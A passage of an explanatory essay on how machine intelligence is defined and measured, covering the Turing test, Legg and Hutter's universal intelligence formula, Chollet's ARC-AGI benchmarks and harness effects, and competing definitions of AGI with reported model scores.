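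Setting the test aside can be defended as learning, because every test rests on a hypothesis and a pass can refute it. Turing expected the interrogator to ask about poetry, arithmetic and chess, so that only a machine with wide intellectual abilities could win. In San Diego, interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games and made small talk in 61%. GPT-4.5's win rate rose from 36% to 73% when the researchers told the same model what sort of person to imitate. Interrogators also did well when they took a witness's ignorance of something an AI system should know as a sign that the witness was human.

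In Block's example of an honest revision, Jones plays two grandmasters at once and seems brilliant, until we discover that he is copying each one's moves against the other. We then stop calling him a genius because we have learned that his results were misleading evidence of genius, and the meaning of the word stays the same.

For the imitation game, the evidence favours learning. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it can write programs and solve mathematical problems that ELIZA can't. A test that rates the two equally greatly understates GPT-4o's intelligence and probably overstates ELIZA's. This is a reason to stop using the game to measure intelligence, but not to conclude that the models that passed lack it, because the score is poor evidence either way.

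### How to recognise an honest revision

The best protection is to write down the criterion before seeing the result. Segersven and Henttonen preregistered a criterion under which the model would pass if the judges' final accuracy didn't differ significantly from chance. They also preregistered their prediction that it would fail, then reported that it had passed. But this criterion determined only whether the model passed. A critic can accept that it did and still deny that the result matters, so they also need to write down beforehand what a pass would show.

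Where nobody did this, the date of an objection can help show whether it was invented to avoid an unwelcome result. Block published his more than forty years before the San Diego experiment, so it was not a reaction to that result. It also matters whether a critic treats passes and failures alike. Someone who used to cite failed Turing tests as evidence that machines can't think should give at least some weight to a pass, or admit that the failures weren't evidence either.

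A revised criterion should also work when applied to people. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest founded in 1991, originally offered its grand prize for passing a two-player Turing test. According to Temtsin and colleagues, the organisers later required a robot body as well, partly because some chatbots were making progress without showing any capacity for thought. No machine had won the grand prize by then. The organisers had found a real fault in the test, but requiring a body doesn't fix it. A severely paralysed person can think but might fail a test of bodily action.

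Jones and Bergen suggest future tests could last for hours, use experts as interrogators and pay them for accuracy. People who believe such a test would measure intelligence could say now what win rate, over how many games, would convince them. Those who disagree could name the ability that a winning machine might still lack and describe a task that would reveal it.

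## Intelligence as the ability to learn: a universal formula and the ARC puzzles

Block's lookup table can hold a conversation, but it can't learn, because every reply was in the table before the conversation began. Two later definitions of intelligence focus on learning. In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter published a formula that scores an agent on how well it performs in every environment a computer could simulate. The formula has stayed the same, but nobody can compute it. In 2019 François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and released visual puzzles to go with the definition. These are easy to mark, but their organisers have already replaced them twice.

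### One formula for every agent

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what expert definitions of intelligence have in common, and settled on an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned that phrase into mathematics:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which can be a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons.
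- μ is an environment, which receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- Σ means adding up the results over all the environments that a computer could simulate. The total, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

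One of their environments is a game with two coins. In each round the player guesses whether the toss will produce 0, 1 or 2 heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The best policy is to guess 1 every time if the coins are fair, but if they are heavily biased, a player who notices and changes the guess will earn more. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it can do well across many environments only by learning.

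The more structure an environment has, the lower its K. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print it in a loop, whereas a random string of the same length almost certainly has no short program. Each extra bit of K halves an environment's weight in the sum, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has about a millionth.

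Legg and Hutter couldn't weight all environments equally, because there are infinitely many. They gave simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the data. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and continues with 58. On an IQ test, 10 would be the correct answer, so such tests already reward this preference for simplicity.

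*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights have to shrink eventually as environments get more complicated, or the sum could be infinite, but they needn't halve with each added bit of complexity. Someone who cares about hospitals could reasonably give a simulated hospital more weight than a thousand simple coin games.

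The formula ranks simple agents much as one would expect. Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is a single environment with a small weight and it can do nothing else. A basic program that only records which action has earned the most reward after each observation scores higher, because it can exploit a little structure in almost every environment. Legg and Hutter didn't know how a human would score. Much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses, so they thought people might not be far ahead of some learning algorithms.

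They also answered Block. If an agent succeeds in a huge range of environments, they "simply do not care" whether it uses a clever algorithm or a gigantic table.

### A fixed definition that nobody can compute

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that wouldn't have to be rewritten when technology changed, and they compared the problem to defining randomness. A sequence is random if it has no significant regularity, but statisticians can check for only a limited number of regularities. If they defined randomness as passing those checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter concluded that when a test turns out to be weak, researchers should look for a better test rather than change the concept.

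Under their definition, the highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment and every possible future before each action. No computer could run AIXI, so real systems shouldn't bunch together at the measure's upper limit as they do at the ceiling of a benchmark.

However, nobody can calculate the score, because it depends on the shortest program that describes each environment. To find that program, someone would have to run all the shorter ones and see what they produce. Some of those never stop, and no general method can identify which.

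A less obvious difficulty is that K depends on the language of the programs. Legg and Hutter specify the language by choosing a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs. Switching to another machine changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. That may sound negligible, but two bits can be enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose there are only two environments, A and B, and two agents with these expected rewards:

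| | Reward in A | Reward in B | Total if K(A) = 3 and K(B) = 5 | Total if K(A) = 5 and K(B) = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.119 | 0.053 |
| Agent 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.066 | 0.122 |

On the first machine, A has a weight of 2⁻³ = 0.125 and B has a weight of 2⁻⁵ = 0.03125. Agent 1's total is 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.2, or about 0.119, which easily beats agent 2's. On the second machine the lengths are swapped, and agent 2 wins by an even larger margin, although both agents behave as before in both environments.

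Legg and Hutter acknowledged the problem but expected it to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, for any agent a computer can run, someone can choose a reference machine that puts the agent's score as close to the maximum as they like. Such a machine gives nearly all the weight to an environment that permanently withholds rewards from any agent that departs from the favoured agent's behaviour. They concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

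Nobody would choose such a machine by accident, but ruling it out requires a principled way to say which machines are natural, and Legg and Hutter admitted that nobody had found an elegant one. Intelligence scores depend on the reference machine much as early temperature readings depended on the liquid in the thermometer. Kelvin eventually found a temperature scale that didn't depend on any liquid, but universal intelligence has no equivalent so far.

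Researchers have built approximations, such as José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which uses letter sequences like those in IQ tests. It measures their complexity with a computable substitute for K that also counts a program's running time. The sequence "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9 and continues with m. The sequence "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because it interleaves a series going forwards with one going backwards. Each question has one answer that is clearly simpler than the rest, so the choice of reference machine matters less. Legg and Hutter reported that people's results on the test were intuitively reasonable, but they criticised it as static. They wrote that success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator", and a candidate taking the C-Test only watches a pattern and never acts.

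Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tested agents that act in an environment. They generated the environments as random programs in a very small programming language and averaged the rewards each agent earned. This makes the measure practical for comparing simple learning algorithms, but the scores depend on the language, because environments with short programs in it turn up more often.

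### Chollet's case against measuring skill

Universal intelligence does not depend on how much computation an agent needs. Legg and Hutter defended this by imagining a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a human. They argued that we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller, so they treated efficiency as important but separate from intelligence.

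Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as efficiency in learning. He argued that a high level of skill is weak evidence of a system's intelligence, because developers can produce skill by building their own knowledge into the system or by training it so extensively that it rarely has to handle anything new. In either case, the intelligence may belong to the developers. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his work, quotes him distinguishing intelligence, which is a process, from skill, which is the output of that process.

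Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. His full formula is long, but its core is an average over tasks of this ratio:

generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is the share of a solution that the system couldn't have got from its training. Prior knowledge is what it had before it started the task, and experience is the information it received while learning. Suppose two students take a Portuguese course and get the same mark in the exam. One already spoke Spanish, and the other spoke only Finnish. They are equally skilled in Portuguese, but on Chollet's definition the Finnish speaker showed more intelligence, because she started with less relevant knowledge.

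The definition also gives Block's machine an intelligence of zero, however well it talks, because the machine never has to generalise. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, a large enough lookup table would count as intelligent.

The 2024 dialogue doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, though it accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. One reason for doubt is that a retired judge might learn slowly but give excellent advice, which many people would call intelligence but Chollet would call skill.

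### From the formula to the puzzles

Chollet's formula can't be computed either, because he defines its terms by the lengths of shortest programs. As a practical substitute, he created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few example pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The candidate has to work out the rule and produce the output for a new input, with every cell correct.

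In one of the public puzzles, the inputs show green outlines on a black background. The outputs are identical except that black cells completely enclosed by a green outline turn yellow. Cells inside an outline with a gap stay black, but an outline counts as closed even where its green cells touch only at their corners. Someone who saw only the smallest example might wrongly think that a black cell turns yellow when it has green on its left and right. That rule fails for an enclosure three cells wide, where the middle cell turns yellow with no green next to it.

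The puzzles control the terms in Chollet's formula, but the score, which is the percentage of puzzles solved, doesn't measure those terms. The puzzles limit the role of prior knowledge by requiring only basic ideas about objects, numbers, shapes and goals that people acquire in early childhood. They limit experience by giving only a few examples, and they require generalisation because each puzzle has a different rule.

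This leaves a large gap between the formula and the test. If a developer trains a system on a million similar generated puzzles, the extra experience should lower the system's intelligence on Chollet's definition, other things being equal, but its ARC score will probably rise. Chollet conceded in 2019 that ARC didn't quantify generalisation and that its validity was still unproven. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that his approach may tie intelligence so closely to one class of puzzle that the benchmark measures aptitude for those puzzles instead.

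### Three versions in seven years

ARC-AGI-1 is easy for people in the sense that almost every puzzle has been solved by someone, though not by everyone. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 1,700 people and found an average score of 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. Of the 800 puzzles in that set and the easier training set combined, 790 were solved by at least one person.

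AI systems did much worse for five years. Then in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored about 88%, using an enormous amount of computing on each puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, puts the cost at $4,500 per puzzle, against $12 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a year later. The survey also found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed by a factor of more than a thousand. The benchmark is meant to measure efficiency, and accuracy alone doesn't show these differences, so the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that now runs the tests, plots scores against cost.

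The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The puzzles still use grids, but they are harder to solve by trying huge numbers of candidate rules. Many puzzles combine several rules or have a rule that changes with the context. The organisers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts, and the average participant scored about 60%. A cheaper configuration of o3 that had scored 76% on the first version scored about 4%. The best entry in that year's competition, which limits computing power, scored 24% at $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

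ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, is a set of games. At each step the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the actions do and what the goal is. In one game, the player finds a way through a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the earlier versions as tests of passive intelligence and the third as a test of adapting to interactive environments. Legg and Hutter made the same distinction in 2007 when they criticised the C-Test.

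The score changed too. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, lists several resources an intelligent system might economise on, including data, time, computing power and risk. It makes the "opinionated decision" to replace them all with the number of actions a player needs in an unfamiliar game. To set the human baseline, the organisers tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions on each level among those who completed it. A system scores 100% if it completes every level without exceeding that level's baseline.

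Research & Development World, a trade publication, reported that every frontier system tested at the launch scored below 1%, with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scoring highest at 0.5%. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In another run, at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

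| Version | Average or baseline for people | Early AI results | Best result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 64% | 88% at $4,500 per task (o3, 2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | about 60% | 24% at $0.20 per task (competition, 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | median number of actions = 100% | 0.5% (Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 100% |

The last column comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, where ten of the models released since June score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. They may all be failing the same faulty or ambiguous item, in which case 98.5% is the real ceiling. Either way, the first version can no longer distinguish between these models. It took five years for a system to score above 85% on the first version, a little over a year on the second, and less than six months on the third.

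The third version also has a built-in limit. A system that needs half as many actions as people gets the same 100% as one that needs exactly as many, so the score can't show how far systems exceed the human baseline.

Costs are harder to compare on the games. The organisers report the total for the whole set, which was $18,817 for Astra's best run. Human participants received $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. Most of that pays for people's time, so the organisers also estimated that the electricity to power a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Neither figure is clearly a fair comparison with a computing bill. Counting actions avoids this problem, but a system that calculates for an hour before each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves immediately.

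Small systems have also improved. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the year's ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25% on the private puzzles, up from 24% for the previous winner. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that runs offline on a few graphics processors and scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. When the system plays a game, it keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the hypotheses it has ruled out. Frieder attributes the results to many complementary design and training choices. Under Chollet's definition, some of those choices are prior knowledge supplied by the developer, which the scores don't adjust for.

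### The same model at 63% and 99.9%

Astra's 99.9% depends on its harness, the software that connects a model to a test. In the organisers' standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down, and Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The other harness, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting.

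GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3 had puzzled OpenAI, since the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history tripled the score. With these changes, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the official leaderboard.

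In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues went further with a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.33% in the official harness. The procedure was generous, because they reran games where the model scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Even so, the official score greatly understated what the model could do with different software around it.

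The harness can change which model comes first. Faisal reports that in the standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%. With its adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100%, while ARC Prize's table lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, apparently also with an adapter. This is a real example of the problem with the two reference machines, because the order of the same models depends on a choice that the definition of intelligence doesn't settle.

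ARC Prize now reports both results because the standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human players, though they had no notepad or code interpreter, could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

### Did the definition stay fixed?

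The history of ARC looks like an application of Legg and Hutter's advice. Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and the organisers kept that definition while replacing each test that was no longer useful. Good evidence supports this account. Chollet's 2019 paper already discussed efficiency in computing, time, energy and risk. The case for interactive tests is even older, so it was not invented to undermine o3's success. The organisers also stated what would count as beating ARC-AGI-3 before any system came close.

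The wording of the definition has changed less than its content. Chollet's formula divides by prior knowledge and experience. The organisers later added cost in dollars, and then made the number of actions the official score. These standards can conflict, since a system trained on thousands of similar games would look inefficient by the first and efficient by the last. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that Chollet's definition does not depend on whether a system sets its own goals, but ARC-AGI-3 lists goal-setting as one of the four abilities it tests. A system could therefore be highly intelligent by the 2019 definition and still fail the 2026 test because it needs to be told the goal.

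A more basic objection is that the organisers choose each version because current systems fail it. They write in *ARC Prize 2025* that every version is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". If designers search for tasks that AI systems find hard, the systems will score badly at first whatever their general level of ability. The 0.5% score at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 was therefore weak evidence that AI systems in general were unintelligent.

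The organisers largely accept the description and defend the practice. ARC Prize says it aims to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It makes sense to look for what is missing where systems fail, and the tests have to change as the systems improve. The organisers also said when they launched ARC-AGI-3, before Astra's result, that saturating it would not prove that a system had general intelligence.

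This reply works if people read the scores as the organisers intend. A low score means that at least one gap remains, and a high score means that this gap has closed. Neither measures the total size of the gaps, so nobody can chart AI's overall intelligence by joining up the results from the three versions. It also matters that ordinary people can do the tasks. Because of that restriction, the designers can't pick a task merely because it is hard, and a failure reveals a difference between people and machines.

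The organisers' emphasis has shifted, though. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, written when the best models were still failing, presented the games as making the same demands on an agent as real-world tasks. After Astra's success, the organisers stressed that the games have fixed mechanics and closed goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. Both statements can be true, but a reader who saw only the first would have expected a pass to mean more.

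The organisers also acknowledged that one of their predictions had failed. Before the launch, they expected that AI systems would need many more actions than people, even when they completed a game, but Astra needed fewer. By the organisers' own measure, it acquired the skill more efficiently than a typical person on these games. They can still deny that it is generally intelligent, because the definition covers any skill a human can acquire and the games test very few.

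ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says the foundation hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027, will make it harder to claim that only the test changes. It targets the "invention gap", tasks that require new ideas and not just applying known ones. Most people wouldn't call invention acquiring a skill, though it might count as an extreme case of generalising from little experience. Many people also find it hard. If ordinary volunteers can't do the new tasks, the organisers will have to drop the requirement that their tests be easy for humans, and a low score will no longer show that machines lack something most people have.

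## Artificial general intelligence: different definitions, different verdicts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that is about as capable as a human across many kinds of tasks. People agree on little beyond that. ARC Prize defines it by how efficiently a system learns new skills, while other definitions are based on which mental abilities a system has or how much paid work it can do. In October 2025, two overlapping teams that included researchers from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a measure of mental abilities and a measure of paid work. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% on the first and 1.7% on the second.

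### Ten abilities borrowed from psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper measures this using ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognition. Psychologists built the theory by applying factor analysis to a century of ability tests. Factor analysis looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well, and treats each group as a sign of an underlying ability. Each of the ten abilities makes up 10% of the score, and a system that scores 100% counts as an AGI.

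| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
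| Long-term memory storage | Retell a story two days later | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; answer without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The definition specifies tasks and leaves the choice of test questions partly open. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This protects the definition from contamination and saturation better than a fixed set of questions would, but two graders may give the same system different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and suggest that readers judge whether a grader's decisions are reasonable.

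The most striking result is that GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage. In these tests, the system is given some information, then the equivalent of 48 hours of other experiences, and is then asked about the information in a new session with external tools switched off. It might have to recall the plot of a 3,000-word story, repeat a phone number or encrypt a message with a cipher it learned earlier. In another test, a user asks the system to use the Oxford comma, and the tester checks a week later whether it still does so without a reminder.

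Developers can work around the problem by putting a great deal of material into the context window, the text a model can take in at once, or by letting the model search a store of documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long contexts require a lot of computation and don't scale to tasks that take weeks, and that searching a database is no substitute for learning from experience.

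A firm that wants an AI bookkeeper may not care whether the system remembers last month's conversation or looks it up in a file, as long as it uses the information correctly. A forgetful accountant can likewise work well from good notes, but a psychologist testing the accountant's memory would take the notes away. The zero is a fair result for the model without tools, but it could greatly understate what the model can do with them.

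### Are equal weights defensible?

On-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts people's results on other mental tests, which might justify giving it extra weight. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights instead because the correlation may not hold for AI systems. They describe the equal weights as agnostic and concede that other weights could be reasonable.

The choice of weights greatly affects how close GPT-5 seems to AGI. If knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning counted double, at 20% each, and the other six abilities shared the remaining 20%, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 79%. If those four counted for only 5% each and the other six shared 80%, the total would fall to 46%. No set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, though, because GPT-5 scored at least as high on all ten abilities.

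The weights within each ability also affect the total score. Hendrycks and colleagues relate the ARC puzzles to two parts of on-the-spot reasoning, induction and adaptation, which together are worth five points out of 100. A system that went from failing all three versions of ARC to mastering them might therefore gain only five points.

Adding up the scores also lets a strength in one ability compensate for a weakness in another. This fits poorly with the paper's analogy of the mind as an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. Multiplying the ten scores would fit better, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both get zero, and the measure would miss all the progress between them. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

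Most well-educated adults would score below 100% on the test, even though the definition uses a well-educated adult as its standard. Full marks in mathematics require competition-level algebra and multivariable calculus, and full marks in induction require a result at or above the 90th percentile of the human population. A blind professor would lose most of the points for visual processing and some of those for working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not just someone with a degree.

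### Abilities that no human has

Factor analysis can find only abilities in which people differ. Nobody can read a thousand pages in a minute or split into 500 copies to work on a problem, so a theory based on human test results has no category for either. The scoring also stops at roughly the level of a very capable person. GPT-5 already got full marks in mathematics, so GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't have scored higher, even though it solved the cycle double cover conjecture.

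A list like this gives superhuman performance no more than a full score, and it omits some abilities entirely. The total would therefore understate a system's abilities if read as a measure of everything it can do, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend it that way. They reserve "superintelligence" for systems that greatly exceed humans in almost every domain, and have separate terms for dangerous abilities, such as "Pandemic AI" for a system that can engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. They note that some of these could arrive before AGI, so a government that waited for a score of 100% before addressing the risk of pandemics could act too late.

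### Work that a client would accept

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, how a system remembers a client doesn't matter as long as its work is good. But nobody has a complete list of economically valuable work, and what belongs on the list changes with technology. When electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, those people moved to jobs calculators couldn't do.

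*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers part of the list with 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the website Upwork. Each project consists of the client's brief, any files needed, and the work a professional delivered. In one, the client wants a 3D model and realistic images of her engagement ring with a differently cut stone. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the whole set represents more than 6,000 hours of work.

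An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the professional. Three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The evaluators agreed with one another about 94% of the time, though agreement is easier when nearly all the work is bad. At launch, the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects. Some agents delivered corrupted files, and some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes.

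The scores then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) had reported 16.1% for Fable 5 in July. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that the 16.1% figure covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the rate it listed for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

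Some of the increase came from the extra help the agents received. By the time of the Fable 5 evaluation, the Center for AI Safety was giving each agent a desktop computer with over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. The earlier models might have done better with the same help, so the 2.5% figure may have understated what they could do.

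Human evaluators are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing them with an AI judge calibrated on earlier models. The judge ranked the models almost correctly but passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas humans had passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A judge could discover this only by opening and inspecting the 3D file, which requires the same computer skills that the agents lack.

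On this evidence, Fable 5.2 doesn't meet the charter's definition of AGI. It passed on fewer than half the projects, and a pass requires only equal quality, whereas the charter requires an AGI to "outperform" humans. Even a score of 51% wouldn't settle the question. The index excludes physical work, teamwork and anything that involves talking to the client, so the score is probably too high as an estimate for the whole economy. But the index also contains relatively little software and writing, where AI systems are strongest, which biases the estimate downward.

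Work inside a company may be harder to automate than a self-contained project. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the results. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two in the title, which lead its index of AI capabilities.

### Levels instead of a threshold

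In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Meredith Ringel Morris, proposed rating a system's performance separately from its generality instead of giving a single yes or no. An "Emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person, and a "Competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult. The next two levels require reaching the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a system at the top level outperforms everyone. A chess program can reach a high level at its one task without being general.

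*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* recounts that this scheme classed the leading language models as "Emerging AGI". Most earlier ideas of AGI correspond to the "Competent" level, which no public system had reached. The same scheme could therefore support both the claim that AGI had existed for years and the claim that it hadn't arrived.

Whether today's models are "Competent" depends on which tasks are used to judge them, because the levels have no fixed list of tasks. Someone who used mathematics problems and the ARC games would probably conclude that they are, but on the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 fell short of a professional on most projects.

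| Definition | What counts | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten human abilities | GPT-5: 57% | Not AGI |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Fable 5.2: 41.3% of freelance projects | Not AGI |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Performance and generality | Leading language models at the first level | "Emerging AGI", but not "Competent" |

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives a mathematical account of why such verdicts differ. A claim that a system is general has no definite meaning, he argues, until it specifies the tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use. For a finite list of tasks, his measure of generality is a weighted average:

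G = Σ μ(τ) × Π(τ, A, B)

Here τ is a task, μ(τ) is its share of the total, and Π(τ, A, B) is how well system A performs it within budget B. Hendrycks and colleagues set μ at 0.1 for each of ten abilities, and in the automation rate it is 1/240 for each project, though neither value follows from the word "general".

In the launch data for the Remote Labor Index, the choice of μ changes the ranking of two models. xAI's Grok 4 completed 2.1% of the projects and GPT-5 completed 1.7%, a difference of one project. But the projects GPT-5 completed were worth $1,180, and Grok 4's were worth $858. Grok 4 therefore ranks higher if every project counts equally, but weighting projects by their dollar value puts GPT-5 ahead. Both models completed too few projects for either ranking to be strong evidence of which was better.

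Majumdar also proves that a tiny change in the mix of tasks can turn an AGI into a non-AGI. But if scores run from 0 to 1, replacing 1% of the tasks can move the average by at most 0.01, so only a system within 0.01 of the threshold could change category. Another of his results is that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. People can still collect good evidence about a particular system.

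### The claim that AGI is already here

In a 2026 *Nature* article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, the academics Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks answered yes. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had made a similar claim in *Noema* in October 2023, the year GPT-4 was released. GPT-4 scored 27% on the ten abilities.

One good argument for this position is that human intelligence is uneven too. No one is good at everything, and some people with brain injuries can't form new long-term memories but still converse, reason and solve problems. We would say these people have a serious disability, not that they lack general intelligence. If so, a score of zero for memory storage doesn't by itself show that GPT-5 lacked general intelligence.

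*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) cites the *Nature* article as an example of the confusion that the term AGI causes. It replies that language alone isn't enough for intelligence, and mentions a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. This is a poor test of intelligence, because a severely paralysed person would fail it. The paper's related point, that human intelligence adapts well to unfamiliar surroundings, is stronger. But the ARC games test this adaptability without requiring a body, and GPT-6 Astra has since scored 99.9% on them.

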